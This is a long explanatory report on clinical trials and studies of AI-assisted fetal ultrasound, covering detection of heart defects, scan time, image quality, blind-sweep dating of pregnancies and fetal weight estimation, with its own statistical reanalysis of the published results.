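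No results from SCAN-AId have been published. The trial was due to run from February to September 2024, but its record was last updated in May 2024 and its status is now listed as "unknown", according to AI Analytics' *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation*. The same team also registered a follow-up, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Comparative Study of AI Methods for Fetal Diagnostic Accuracy in Ultrasound*, which is listed as not yet enrolling. It would use a second AI system, which the researchers describe as independent of the operator, to predict fetal weight from the students' scans. If this system is accurate even on the control group's scans, teaching beginners to find perfect planes may matter less for estimating weight.

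### Whether help for novices hinders experts

Guidance gives novices information they lack but experts already have. Experts must still read the guidance and compare it with their own judgement, which takes time and attention. Help that is useful to novices therefore becomes less useful, or even harmful, as people gain skill. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

The Copenhagen Academy for Medical Education and Simulation, which also sponsors SCAN-AId, has registered a trial to test for this effect. Tundra Space's *Impact of AI Feedback on Ultrasound Biometry Accuracy Across the Expertise Levels* lists 25 novices, 25 intermediates and 25 experts. Within each level, chance decides who measures the fetus with AI feedback and who measures without it. The main outcome is the mean absolute percentage error in estimated weight:

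(100 ÷ n) × the sum of |estimated weight − birth weight| ÷ birth weight,

where n is the number of estimates. If two babies weigh 3,000 g each and the estimates are 3,300 g and 2,850 g, the errors are 10% and 5%, and the mean is 7.5%. Birth weight is a better standard than an expert's estimate, although the fetus may grow between the scan and the birth. The researchers will also record image quality, mental workload and the time taken. At the end of March 2026, the trial had not started recruiting. It is due to finish in March 2027.

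The trial may be too small to show whether the benefit of AI differs between experience levels. Each level has only 12 or 13 people with AI and 12 or 13 without. Suppose the average errors of individuals at the same level have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The benefits to novices and experts would then have to differ by about 8 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI cut the novices' error by 6 points and made no difference to the experts, the trial would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the effect.

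Lenning and colleagues found the opposite pattern in scans of adult hearts. They gave 14 novices 20 minutes of teaching, then asked them and 10 residents with more experience to find one view of the heart in three volunteers, with and without AI. The software labelled the heart's structures, graded the image and suggested how to move the probe.

| Result | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experienced without AI | Experienced with AI |
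|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 75 seconds | 136 seconds | 66 seconds | 98 seconds |
| All essential structures visible | 59% | 57% | 67% | 87% |
| Correct imaging plane | 17% | 26% | 37% | 60% |

The improvement in imaging plane was 23 percentage points for the experienced residents, which was statistically significant, and 9 points for the novices, which was not. In a study this small, the 14-point difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the AI helped the experienced residents more.

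Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices couldn't handle the probe well enough to benefit from the advice. They note that earlier studies had found better images among novices, and that most of those studies had given at least an hour of training. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, a companion study with the same design, had 14 novices and 10 experienced residents look for a view of the upper right abdomen. It found no immediate benefit from software that labelled the organs and graded the image. Both studies fit with Lei and colleagues' finding that better views appeared only after at least 40 practice scans.

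### Software compared with two doctors

AI can also take the measurements itself. *The performance of sonographic antenatal birth weight assessment assisted with artificial intelligence* (Horky, Wasenitz and colleagues, 2025) compared such software with doctors at a German hospital. Each of the 300 fetuses had three weight estimates, from a resident, a senior doctor and software built into the ultrasound machine, so no one was randomised. The mothers had caesareans planned within four days, so the researchers could soon check the estimates against birth weight.

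| Estimate by | Average error | Standard deviation of the errors | Within 10% of birth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor | −132 g | 294 g | 70% |
| Resident | −204 g | 325 g | 62% |
| Software | −338 g | 606 g | 48% |

All three tended to underestimate birth weight, partly because the fetus grew between the scan and the birth. Allowing for 25 g of growth a day raised the share of the software's estimates within 10% of the birth weight to only 51%, compared with 75% for the senior doctor. Adding a fixed amount to every estimate would remove the software's average error but not the wide scatter.

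The software's weight estimates seem to have been close fairly often and badly wrong some of the time. 48% were within 10% of birth weight, whereas only about 36% would have been if the errors had followed a bell curve with the average and standard deviation in the table. This fits the researchers' observation that the software often failed to identify the correct measurements. They show examples in which it underestimated the head, abdomen and femur. An experienced doctor could see that the calipers were in the wrong place, but a beginner might accept the estimated weight.

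The paper doesn't report who held the probe for the software's estimates, so some of the errors may have come from poor scan planes. The study also doesn't show whether the software helps beginners, because the resident was experienced and had a basic ultrasound qualification, and the researchers tested the software as an alternative to the doctors rather than as an aid to them. The study excluded fetuses with known malformations and included only pregnancies near term, so it provides little evidence about measurements at the anomaly scan.

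### The number of scans needed to count missed defects

Lei and colleagues measured the quality of the ultrasound views and the trainees' ability to judge them. None of the live-scanning studies in this section measured whether trainees missed fewer defects.

A trial would have to be much larger to show whether guidance reduces missed heart defects. At a rate of 5 to 8 cases of congenital heart disease per thousand, 2,720 scans of unselected pregnancies would include only about 14 to 22 affected fetuses. In the Dutch study of missed heart defects, perfect planes might have raised detection from 49% to about 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, a trial would need about 146 affected fetuses in each group, or between 18,000 and 29,000 scans per group. It would need even more because scans by the same trainee tend to be similar. Researchers can run a smaller trial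 by deliberately including many fetuses with heart defects, as Day and colleagues did in their trial with qualified sonographers.

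## The randomised trial with qualified sonographers

Day and colleagues could test detection with only 78 pregnant women because 26 of them were carrying a fetus with CHD. Their trial, PROMETHEUS, ran at a London teaching hospital from November 2022 to August 2023. Its public registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* (ISRCTN, 2022), gives the hypothesis that AI would raise detection, shorten scans and reduce sonographers' mental workload. Scans became much shorter and workload fell, but it is still uncertain whether detection changed.

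### How the trial worked

On a typical study day, three women attended, one carrying a fetus with CHD and two carrying fetuses with normal hearts. Two sonographers scanned each woman in turn, and a random number generator determined which of them used AI. Because every woman was scanned both with and without AI, differences between the women, such as their build, could not bias the comparison.

The 58 sonographers, 29 for each method, did anomaly scans independently as part of their normal work. They included 26 radiographers, 29 doctors and 3 nurses or midwives. They knew that a fetus might have an abnormality, but did not know which fetuses did or that the trial was about hearts.

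The sonographers using AI had 15 minutes of training. During the scan, a tablet showed the progress bars and a running estimate of each measurement. The sonographer moved the probe and watched the fetus without stopping to freeze, save or measure anything. Afterwards, the tablet showed one picture of each plane, which the sonographer could accept or swap for one of eight others. The unassisted sonographers saved one picture of each plane themselves and took each of the four measurements three times.

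Both groups had up to 30 minutes and left out some parts of a normal appointment, such as checking the placenta and amniotic fluid. The software made no diagnoses, so detection depended entirely on the sonographers.

### Two sets of detection figures

The trial's main outcome was detection of CHD. The abstract instead gives figures for all structural malformations, which make detection look higher with both methods.

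| Result | With AI | Without AI | Difference in percentage points (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHD: affected fetuses detected | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | 3.8 (−18.9 to 26.6) |
| CHD: unaffected fetuses cleared | 52 of 52 (100%) | 48 of 52 (92.3%) | 7.7 (−0.6 to 16.0) |
| All malformations: affected fetuses detected | 24 of 27 (88.9%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) | 7.4 (−15.9 to 30.7) |
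| All malformations: unaffected fetuses cleared | 50 of 51 (98.0%) | 47 of 51 (92.2%) | 5.9 (−3.8 to 15.5) |

Two fetuses had defects outside the heart, a swollen kidney in one and a club foot in the other. Only one of them also had CHD, so the second analysis has one more affected fetus. Sonographers found the kidney and foot defects both with and without AI, which accounts for at most two of the three extra detections in the AI column. The third must come from a fetus whose heart defect the AI-assisted sonographer missed and who had no other real abnormality.

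A false suspicion probably explains this. Sonographers using AI wrongly suspected four abnormalities: two club feet, a cleft lip and an unusually bright bowel. Three of these four fetuses had CHD. If a sonographer missed the heart defect but referred the woman for a wrongly suspected club foot, the second analysis would count the scan as a success. A specialist might then find the heart defect, but the sonographer would not have detected it. The CHD figures are therefore a better guide to what the sonographers noticed.

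None of the unassisted scans led to a false suspicion outside the heart, but four unassisted scans of normal hearts counted as positive for CHD, and no AI-assisted scans did. If AI made no difference, four errors would all occur with the same scanning method one time in eight, so neither pattern is strong evidence. The trial's 2024 preprint, also by Day and colleagues, described the improvement in specificity as statistically significant (P = 0.046). Its test is unreliable with only four errors, and an exact calculation gives P = 0.125. The published paper omits this claim and gives a confidence interval that includes zero.

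### How large a fall the trial could have missed

To show non-inferiority, the whole confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity had to lie above −25 percentage points. The interval depends mainly on the fetuses for which the two scans disagreed. The paper doesn't list them, but only one combination reproduces its interval:

- both scans detected the defect in 17 fetuses;
- only the AI-assisted scan detected it in 4;
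- only the unassisted scan detected it in 3;
- neither scan detected it in 2.

The difference is (4 − 3) ÷ 26, or 3.8 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to another, is

√(7 − 1²/26) ÷ 26 = 10.1 percentage points,

where 7 is the number of disagreements and 1 is the difference between the 4 and the 3. A 97.5% interval extends 2.24 standard errors either side, from −18.9 to 26.6. (Day and colleagues used 97.5% instead of the usual 95% because they were testing both sensitivity and specificity.)

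The lower limit is above −25, so the trial met its target, but a true fall of 18 points would also fit the data. If unassisted sonographers detect 77 of every 100 affected fetuses, those using AI might detect only 59. England had about 3,750 CHD cases a year in Huang and colleagues' national figures, so the same fall nationwide would mean nearly 700 more missed cases a year.

The result was also close. If the three and the four had been swapped, giving 20 defects detected with AI and 21 without, the interval would have run from −26.6 to 18.9 and the trial would have failed.

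Day and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only large differences and that smaller ones might matter clinically. King's College London, which led the trial, was less careful when it announced that AI could speed up the scan "without reducing the accuracy or reliability of diagnoses".

The trial could equally have missed a substantial benefit. Based on the Dutch figures for missed heart defects, perfect imaging planes might raise detection by about 16 percentage points, which is well within the trial's interval.

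### Which heart defects the trial included

Specialists had already diagnosed all 26 heart defects, and 24 of the women had first seen them because of suspected CHD. The trial therefore included few, if any, of the defects that routine scans miss, which are the ones better scanning would need to find. Day and colleagues had little choice, because they needed to know the true diagnosis before the scans.

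The mix of defects was unusual too. The most common was a right aortic arch, found in eight fetuses. In this condition, the aorta passes to the right of the windpipe instead of the left. Only 10 of the 26 fetuses had one of the four heart defects covered by the English audit of anomaly scans: transposition, tetralogy of Fallot, atrioventricular septal defect or hypoplastic left heart.

The fetuses were also about 25 weeks old on average, four weeks past the end of England's window for the anomaly scan, so their hearts would have been larger and probably easier to see. The sonographers may have been unusually thorough, since each scanned no more than three women and knew to expect abnormalities.

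### Where the saved time came from

The median scan took 11.4 minutes with AI and 19.7 minutes without. The mean saving was 9.3 minutes, with a confidence interval of 7.4 to 11.1, so this result is much more certain than the one for detection. Writing the report took about four minutes with either method, even though the AI group's time included reviewing the saved images.

In an earlier pilot, *Exploring a new paradigm for the fetal anomaly ultrasound scan* (Matthew, Skelton and colleagues, 2021), two sonographers scanned 23 women whose routine scans had been normal, taking turns to use the AI. The sonographers had 20 years' experience between them and were also two of the paper's lead authors. Scans averaged 14.3 minutes with the AI and 21.9 minutes without it, a saving of 7.6 minutes. In a subgroup of the unassisted scans, the picture was frozen for an average of 7.8 minutes while the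 sonographer examined, measured or saved it. This is close to the time saved, which suggests that the AI saved time by removing these pauses, not by helping the sonographers find planes sooner.

The saving may be smaller in ordinary clinics. Matthew and colleagues also analysed recordings of 782 routine anomaly scans, in which the picture was frozen for 19.5% of the time, compared with 38.8% in the pilot. This is possibly because sonographers in the pilot and the trial had to take every measurement three times, whereas many sonographers measure only once. If AI removed all the pauses from a 20-minute routine scan, it would save about 4 minutes. Across the 5,700 mid-pregnancy appointments in Chudleigh's example department, that comes to 380 hours a year, compared with about 880 hours at the trial's rate.

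### Mental workload

After each scan, the sonographers in PROMETHEUS rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers six aspects including mental demand, effort and frustration. The median score was about 35 with AI and 46.5 without (mean difference 10.0, confidence interval 4.6 to 15.4). On a nine-point scale of mental effort, the median was 5 with AI and 6 without.

These ratings are less reliable than the timings. The sonographers knew whether they were using AI, and people who volunteer for such a trial may already favour AI. Each sonographer also used only one method, so none could compare the two directly. Still, scanning plausibly feels easier without stopping a dozen times to measure something. Day and colleagues had expected the lower workload to improve detection by leaving sonographers more attention for the fetus, but the trial was too small to show whether it did.

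### More consistent measurements

The software based each estimate on tens or hundreds of readings per scan and showed the sonographer a margin of error. To test consistency, the researchers also ran the software on the video from each unassisted scan, which gave them AI measurements of the same fetus from two sonographers' scans. For all four body measurements, these agreed more closely than one sonographer's repeated measurements within a single scan.

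The AI measurements also agreed more closely with the unassisted sonographers' measurements than two experienced sonographers' measurements had agreed with each other in a 2012 study by Sarris and colleagues. This comparison is rougher because the two studies measured different fetuses and the researchers first subtracted the average gap between AI and human measurements.

The average gap between the methods was only 0.26 mm for abdominal circumference, but 4.94 mm, or about three days' growth, for head circumference. Nobody knows which method was more accurate, because the trial had no independent measure of fetal size. A hospital that switched methods during a pregnancy could mistake part of the gap for a change in growth unless it corrected for the difference.

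### Worse pictures, then better ones

After the trial, at least two fetal medicine experts judged each saved picture without knowing which method had produced it. They considered a picture clinically acceptable if it was good enough to look for the conditions that the plane should reveal. The preprint gives the results for all 13 planes, including results from an improved version of the software that the researchers later applied to the same scans.

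| Plane | Saved by the sonographer | Saved with AI during the trial | Chosen later with quality software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (transventricular) | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Head (cerebellar) | 81% | 61% | 81% |
| Face profile | 70% | 64% | 72% |
| Lips | 88% | 43% | 54% |
| Four-chamber view | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Left ventricular outflow tract | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Right ventricular outflow tract | 79% | 51% | 67% |
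| Three-vessel and trachea view | 74% | 51% | 65% |
| Abdomen | 91% | 75% | 81% |
| Kidneys | 81% | 51% | 57% |
| Spine (coronal) | 55% | 15% | 57% |
| Spine (sagittal) | 79% | 42% | 39% |
| Femur | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Average | 78% | 55% | 66% |

(The preprint prints 33% for AI-saved pictures of the lips, but its confidence interval of 31 to 56% fits 43%, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.)

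For every plane, the AI-saved pictures were less often acceptable, even though the sonographers could choose from nine candidates. This was partly because of how the software picked those candidates. It often saved several hundred frames of a plane, which it sorted into 20 groups of similar pictures, taking one from each. It then ranked these 20 by their timing in the scan, magnification, sharpness and centring, but not by whether the important structures were clear.

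The researchers later trained software to score image quality, using images that clinicians had graded against a checklist for each plane. For the four-chamber view, the checklist included all four chambers, the wall between the lower two and the point where the walls and valves meet. The software scored every saved frame, then chose nine high-quality frames with some variety, since the top-scoring frames were often nearly identical.

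The new software closed about half the average gap with the sonographers' own pictures. On eight planes, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although with so few pictures a real difference could remain. The sonographers' pictures were still acceptable significantly more often on the other five, including the left outflow tract, where the new software did worse than the old. Among acceptable outflow pictures, experts gave the new software's higher marks than the sonographers', so it sometimes found excellent frames and sometimes unusable ones.

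The comparison also favours the new software because, after the trial, an experienced research sonographer made the final choice from its nine pictures. That sonographer's judgement may account for some of the improvement. No sonographer has yet used the new software live in a published trial.

The AI-saved sets were also stronger on completeness than on image quality. *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* examined scans of 48 of the trial's fetuses. The software found frames for every heart view in all 48, while the unassisted sonographers saved the three-vessel and trachea view in only 41 (85%). But when experts graded the trial's pictures of that view, they accepted only 51% of those saved with AI.

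In the pilot, by contrast, the AI left visible gaps. It obtained satisfactory pictures of only 73% of the required views, while the sonographers obtained 98%. A full set of poor pictures is more likely than a visible gap to lead to an unnoticed error, particularly by a beginner.

### Why the trial doesn't answer the question for beginners

Everyone who scanned in PROMETHEUS could already scan alone. The median experience in fetal ultrasound was 4 years in the AI group and 6 years in the other group. A quarter of the AI group had 3 years or less, but even they did anomaly scans regularly.

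The tool neither suggested how to move the probe nor named missing structures, so it offered little help to a beginner who could not find the planes.

Day and colleagues used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others, to check whether experience or profession affected the results. They found no significant association between either factor and any outcome, but did not publish the figures.

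This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. Across both methods, sonographers did 52 scans of fetuses with CHD and missed 11 of the defects. If the less experienced and more experienced halves of the sonographers each did 26 of these scans, their detection rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points, for example 64% against 94%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of showing a difference. To show that AI helped one half more than the other, the difference in benefit would have to be about twice as large. Comparing people with two years' experience to people with twelve is also little help in predicting how someone would perform in their first month.

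Day and colleagues also describe their findings as reassuring about automation bias, though they acknowledge that they did not study whether sonographers would lose skills by relying on the tool.

### Sending video clips to an expert

A hospital could also use the saved frames to get a second opinion. In the study of 48 fetuses, half of whom had CHD, the researchers took the nine best frames of each heart view and cut a five-second clip around each frame. Five fetal heart experts reviewed the clips and, separately, the still pictures that sonographers had saved in the unassisted scans. They could call a heart normal, abnormal or uncertain.

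The table shows what would happen if a woman were referred whenever either the original sonographer or the expert thought the heart was abnormal. Answers of "uncertain" are counted as normal.

| Method | Affected fetuses flagged | Unaffected fetuses cleared | Median expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted scan alone | 79.2% | 91.7% | None |
| Scan plus review of stills | 89.2% | 83.3% | 1.0 minute |
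| Scan plus review of clips | 97.5% | 76.7% | 3.75 minutes |

Reviewing clips raised both detection and false positives. Among 1,000 pregnancies with 10 affected fetuses, the original scan would find about 8 and flag 82 healthy ones. Adding a review of clips would find nearly all 10 but flag about 230 healthy fetuses. If experts also referred the uncertain cases, the number of healthy fetuses flagged would rise to about 400. There might be fewer false positives in practice, because experts who saw mostly normal hearts would probably become less suspicious.

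The gain may also be overestimated. The clips came from the AI-assisted scan, which a different sonographer had performed, so the combined result benefited from a second scan as well as a second reader. In ordinary use, the expert would review clips from the woman's only scan.

Unlike automatic saving, the review can still help with recognition errors. Using clips alone, and treating uncertain hearts as normal, the experts detected 85.8% of the defects, which suggests that most of the defects were visible in what the sonographers had scanned. But heart specialists are scarce, and at 3.75 minutes per scan, a department with 5,000 pregnancies a year would need more than 300 hours of their time each year.

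### The larger trial now under way

Day and colleagues said that settling the question of detection would take several thousand women. The follow-on trial, FRAIYA, aims to recruit 9,566 women having routine mid-pregnancy scans, according to ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026) (ISRCTN11223725). Women are randomly assigned to a standard scan or to an AI-assisted scan with a second review afterwards. The main outcomes are the length of the scan and the share of abnormalities detected, which the researchers will check against specialist diagnoses and the baby's health after birth. They will also count referrals and repeat scans.

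The trial takes its name from Fraiya, a King's College London spinout that makes both the live tool and the review tool. Nine of PROMETHEUS's 27 authors founded the company and hold shares in it, including Reza Razavi, who leads the new trial. The public National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding the trial with a £1.75 million grant, according to King's College London's *Spinout team awarded £1.75 million NIHR grant for AI-powered fetal ultrasound trial* (2025). The researchers' financial interest makes the registered outcomes and the independent check on diagnoses especially important.

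The trial is running late. The university had expected scanning to start in November 2025 and results to appear in early 2027. Recruitment began in April 2026, and by late May the team was scanning the first participants, according to King's College London's *King's spinout launches study into AI-assisted ultrasound scans* (2026). The registry, last updated in June 2026, lists the trial as recruiting at hospitals in London, Liverpool and East Kent.

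Recruitment is due to end on 5 April 2027 and the whole trial on 30 June 2027. These dates don't fit the planned follow-up, which lasts 26 weeks for each woman and ends when her baby is six weeks old. A woman who joined on the last day would finish in October. Either the trial will run past June or the researchers will lack complete results for many of the women who join in 2027.

Even with 9,566 women, the trial may be too small to measure detection precisely. King's College London puts the rate of congenital abnormalities at about 2% of pregnancies. That would mean about 96 affected fetuses in each group, or fewer, because the trial excludes women whose fetus has a known abnormality. With 96 in each group, detection would have to rise from, say, 60% to 79% for the trial to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement. For CHD alone, at 5 to 8 cases per thousand, each group would have only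 about 24 to 38 affected fetuses, compared with 26 in PROMETHEUS.

If detection improves, it will be hard to say why, because the AI group gets both the live tool and the second review. The improvement could come entirely from the reviewer, so a hospital that wanted only the live tool would not know whether to expect the same benefit. The registered outcomes also don't compare sonographers by experience.

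## Studies in which untrained people did the scanning

In PROMETHEUS, the operators already knew how to find the standard planes. Clinics without a sonographer have no one who can do this, and researchers have tried two solutions. In a blind sweep, the operator moves the probe along a fixed path and software interprets the recording, so nobody has to find a plane. With live guidance, the operator still searches for the plane but gets instructions on how to move the probe. Good evidence supports using blind sweeps to date a pregnancy, but most of the evidence on live guidance with untrained operators comes from scans of adult hearts.

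### How a blind sweep works

The operator spreads gel on the woman's abdomen, places the probe at the start of a line and draws it across the skin at a steady speed without reading the screen. *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* describes six such sweeps, three vertical and three horizontal, which novices made after eight hours of training. A ten-second sweep at 30 frames a second produces 300 frames, which are 1 mm apart if the probe travels 30 cm. Six of these sweeps produce 1,800 frames in one minute of recording.

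The blind sweeps cover most of the uterus, so the recording usually includes slices through the head, abdomen and thighs whichever way the fetus is lying. But the angle of those slices depends on the fetus's position, and the operator doesn't correct it. Because the operator never has to find a standard plane, even a hundred sweeps may not make them any better at obtaining a four-chamber view.

Some software searches the recording for a standard plane after the scan. Kumari and Meena trace this approach to Wolisso in Ethiopia, where health workers with minimal training made the sweeps and a program by van den Heuvel and colleagues found and measured the fetal head. The gestational ages calculated from these measurements fell within the expected range for most women. *Anatomy-Guided Foundation Model Adaptation with Within-Case Prototype Supervision for Standard Plane Detection* (2026) describes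 a 2024 competition that set a similar task for the abdomen. The software had to label each frame of an 840-frame sweep as optimal or suboptimal for measuring abdominal circumference, or as background. Even the best frame may cut the abdomen at a slant. At 32 weeks, a tilt of 20 degrees would add about 8 mm to the measured circumference, equivalent to nearly six days' growth.

Other software estimates the age of the fetus from whatever a frame shows, without needing a standard plane. Benson, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, trained such a network on more than two million images from 78,531 pregnancies. It estimates an age from each image, with an uncertainty that depends on image quality. On images from 742 other fetuses, the average error was 1.7 days at 14 to 18 weeks and 2.8 days at 18 to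 24 weeks.

Uncertainties like these make it possible to combine many frames without letting the bad ones spoil the result. A standard method is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

combined age = Σ(aᵢ ÷ sᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ sᵢ²),

where aᵢ is the age estimated from frame i and sᵢ is its uncertainty in days. Suppose two clear frames give 140 days (uncertainty 3) and 146 days (uncertainty 6), while a blurred one gives 170 days (uncertainty 15). The plain average is 152 days, but the weighted one is 142.

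Like plain averaging, this can't correct an error that every frame shares. If a fetus is small for its age, it looks small in every frame, and the software may underestimate gestational age, as ordinary biometry can.

### Rejecting a poor sweep

An operator may move the probe too fast, lose contact with the skin or stray from the intended path. *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026) notes that these errors are plausible wherever operators have had little training. Software can score each sweep, discard those below a threshold and prompt the operator to repeat them. The mobile system produces feedback scores as well as estimates and runs on a phone without an internet connection, so the operator can repeat a sweep while the woman is still there.

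Rejecting a poor picture leaves a visible gap in the results instead of a possible hidden error. But a check on picture quality won't catch every mistake. In a sweep that starts at the pubic bone, a head in the first frames means the fetus is head down. An operator who runs the sweep backwards may record clear pictures that make a head-down fetus look breech.

### Dating after one day of training

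Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues compared untrained operators with credentialed sonographers in *Diagnostic accuracy of an integrated AI tool*, published in JAMA in 2024. They recruited 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *How AI can improve antenatal estimation of gestational age* (2024), all the women joined in the first trimester, when a sonographer measured the length of the fetus with a probe in the vagina. Fetuses differ little in size so early on, so this length gives an accurate gestational age, which the researchers used as the true age.

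The women came back on a random date between 14 weeks and 27 weeks and 6 days of pregnancy. An untrained operator scanned each woman before the sonographer did, and could not ask the sonographer for help. The operators had attended one day of training on how to position the woman, hold and press the probe, apply gel, use the software and make the sweeps. They used a Butterfly iQ+, a low-cost, battery-powered handheld probe. The sonographers measured the fetus's head, abdomen and thigh bone on a high-specification machine.

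| Result | Untrained operator with AI | Sonographer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 3.19 days | 3.03 days |
| Within 7 days of the true age | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Within 14 days | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The average errors differ by about four hours, which would not change anyone's care. Among the 399 women with both results, the untrained operators' estimate was off by more than a week for about 37 women, and the sonographers' for about 30. The software failed to produce an estimate for only one woman. In women with a body mass index of 30 or more, the difference between the methods was larger but still small, at 0.7 days.

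This is a demanding comparison, because it sets the cheap probe against a qualified person with a good machine rather than against no scan. The main limitation is who took part. Stringer and colleagues excluded twins, women with a body mass index over 40 and fetuses with a known major anomaly. A clinic without ultrasound can't make the same exclusions, because it doesn't know which women are carrying twins. The women in the study had also come for care in the first trimester. Many of those who most need the tool arrive later, and the main result covers pregnancies only up to 28 weeks.

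An editorial published with the study called such techniques "far from a silver bullet", according to AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging*. The editorial argued that ultrasound improves care only where there are also trained staff, basic medicines and somewhere to refer women with complications. The five-country trial supports this argument, because basic scanning had no demonstrable effect on deaths.

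### Chicago and Nairobi

Willis and colleagues at Google Research reported a second test in JAMA Network Open in July 2026. They used scans from 120 women in Chicago to adapt a network trained on an earlier collection of sweeps. They then tested it on 192 other women in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi, at 16 to 36 weeks of pregnancy, according to AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*.

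The mean absolute error was 4.2 days with the AI and 4.5 days with standard clinical assessment, which met the one-day non-inferiority margin set by Willis and colleagues (P < 0.001). The AI's error was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 days in Nairobi, although the AI had been adapted without Kenyan scans. This similarity between sites is better evidence that the AI would work in other clinics than a good average from one hospital would be.

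These errors are larger than those in Stringer and colleagues' study, but the software isn't necessarily worse. Willis and colleagues included women up to eight weeks later in pregnancy, when fetuses of the same age differ more in size. Standard assessment was also less accurate in their study than in Stringer and colleagues'.

Only five people did the scanning, and none had used ultrasound before. The two operators in Chicago had a handout, spoken instructions and a brief demonstration. The researchers revised the training for the three in Nairobi and added six hours of hands-on practice. The software rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago and 1.8% in Nairobi.

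If each woman has six sweeps and rejections are independent, a rejection rate of 7.9% means that 39% of women need at least one sweep repeated, while a rate of 1.8% means that 10% do. Six hours of practice would be a small amount of training for that reduction. But the two groups also worked in different hospitals with different patients. One group had two operators and the other had three, so a single clumsy or careful person could account for much of the gap. Five operators are also too few to show how much a larger group would vary.

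*Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a planned study with a larger group of operators. It will recruit 969 women at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Trained midwives will scan the women with a handheld probe and commercial sweep software at 11 to 13 weeks and again at 14 to 27 weeks, and sonographers will provide the reference gestational age.

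Evidence from ordinary clinics in poorer countries is still scarce. Kumari and Meena note that only one of the 17 studies in the meta-analysis *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation* came from a low- or middle-income country. The meta-analysis found an average error of 2.55 days for software that used sweeps and 4.32 days for software that used still images. The two averages come from different studies, so they don't show that sweeps are more accurate than stills.

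### Position and weight

Dating pregnancies is the best-tested use of blind sweeps, but there are others. A Gates Foundation (2025) presentation lists seven targets for sweep software: fetal age, position and weight, multiple pregnancy, amniotic fluid volume, placenta location, and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. These cover much of the basic scan that WHO recommends before 24 weeks, though not the heartbeat. The list includes no structural defects.

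Finding the position of the fetus may not require a full set of sweeps. *Determining Fetal Orientations From Blind Sweep Ultrasound Video* (2025) describes a method that uses five vertical sweeps, designed to capture the head wherever it lies. In most of the successful cases, one sweep up the midline was enough. The researchers therefore suggest that the operator start with that sweep and let the software analyse it before doing any more.

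Sweeps have estimated fetal weight more accurately than conventional measurements. In *AI Estimation of Fetal Weight From Ultrasound Sweeps of the Gravid Abdomen*, Pokaprakarn, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) trained a network on American and Zambian pregnancies and tested it on 970 visits within a week of birth. The network's average error was 218 g, compared with 260 g for a standard formula based on biometry. Estimates were within 10% of the true weight in 71% of cases with sweeps and 63% with biometry.

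The difference matters most for babies of 4,000 g or more, who are more likely to get stuck during birth. When each method was set to wrongly flag 5% of smaller babies, the sweeps identified 73% of the large ones and biometry identified 62%. If 100 babies in 1,000 were that large, the sweeps would find 11 more of them than biometry, and either method would wrongly flag 45 smaller babies.

A network that estimates fetal weight from whole sweeps doesn't depend on one set of caliper measurements, unlike the measuring software that did poorly in Horky and colleagues' study. However, the data came partly from routine clinical imaging, and the abstract doesn't describe the operators as untrained. The study shows that sweeps contain enough information to estimate weight, but not how well a newcomer's sweeps would work.

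*Foundation Model-driven Key Anatomy Frame Selection for Blind-sweep Ultrasound* (2026) addresses the same task by selecting the frames that show key structures and compressing near-duplicates. It uses sweeps because weight estimates from standard planes become much less accurate when an inexperienced operator takes the images.

### Why an accurate date says nothing about defects

A fetus with transposition of the great arteries usually has a head, abdomen and thigh bone of normal size, so software can date it correctly without detecting the heart defect. At the usual rate, only two or three fetuses in 400 pregnancies would have congenital heart disease. Stringer and colleagues also excluded fetuses with a known major anomaly, and nobody checked the sweeps for defects.

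Women or staff may mistake the sweep for a full scan. A woman who is correctly told that her baby is 22 weeks old and head down may reasonably think that someone has checked the baby, and skip an available anomaly scan that could have found a defect. Where no anomaly scan is available, she loses nothing by this, but the clinic still needs to tell her what the sweep can't show.

Some defects could also make the estimated age wrong. If excess fluid has enlarged the head, for example, software trained on normal fetuses may overestimate the age. The output would still be a plausible number of weeks, with nothing to show the operator that the head was abnormal.

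In *AI-Driven Three-Dimensional Reconstruction of Fetal Cardiovascular Pathways from Ultrasound Sweep Videos*, Harada, Komatsu and colleagues (2026) studied recorded sweeps from Japanese hospitals of 160 normal fetuses and 6 with congenital heart disease. In several of those 6, the great vessels arose from the wrong place. Each sweep lasted 10 to 15 seconds and passed through the four-chamber view and two views of the vessels above it.

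The software outlines the left and right sides of the circulation in each frame, then stacks the frames into a rough three-dimensional model. This helps because a misplaced vessel may look normal in any single slice and be recognizable as a defect only when someone follows it from one slice to the next. The model is not to scale because the probe's position was not recorded and the heart kept beating during the sweep.

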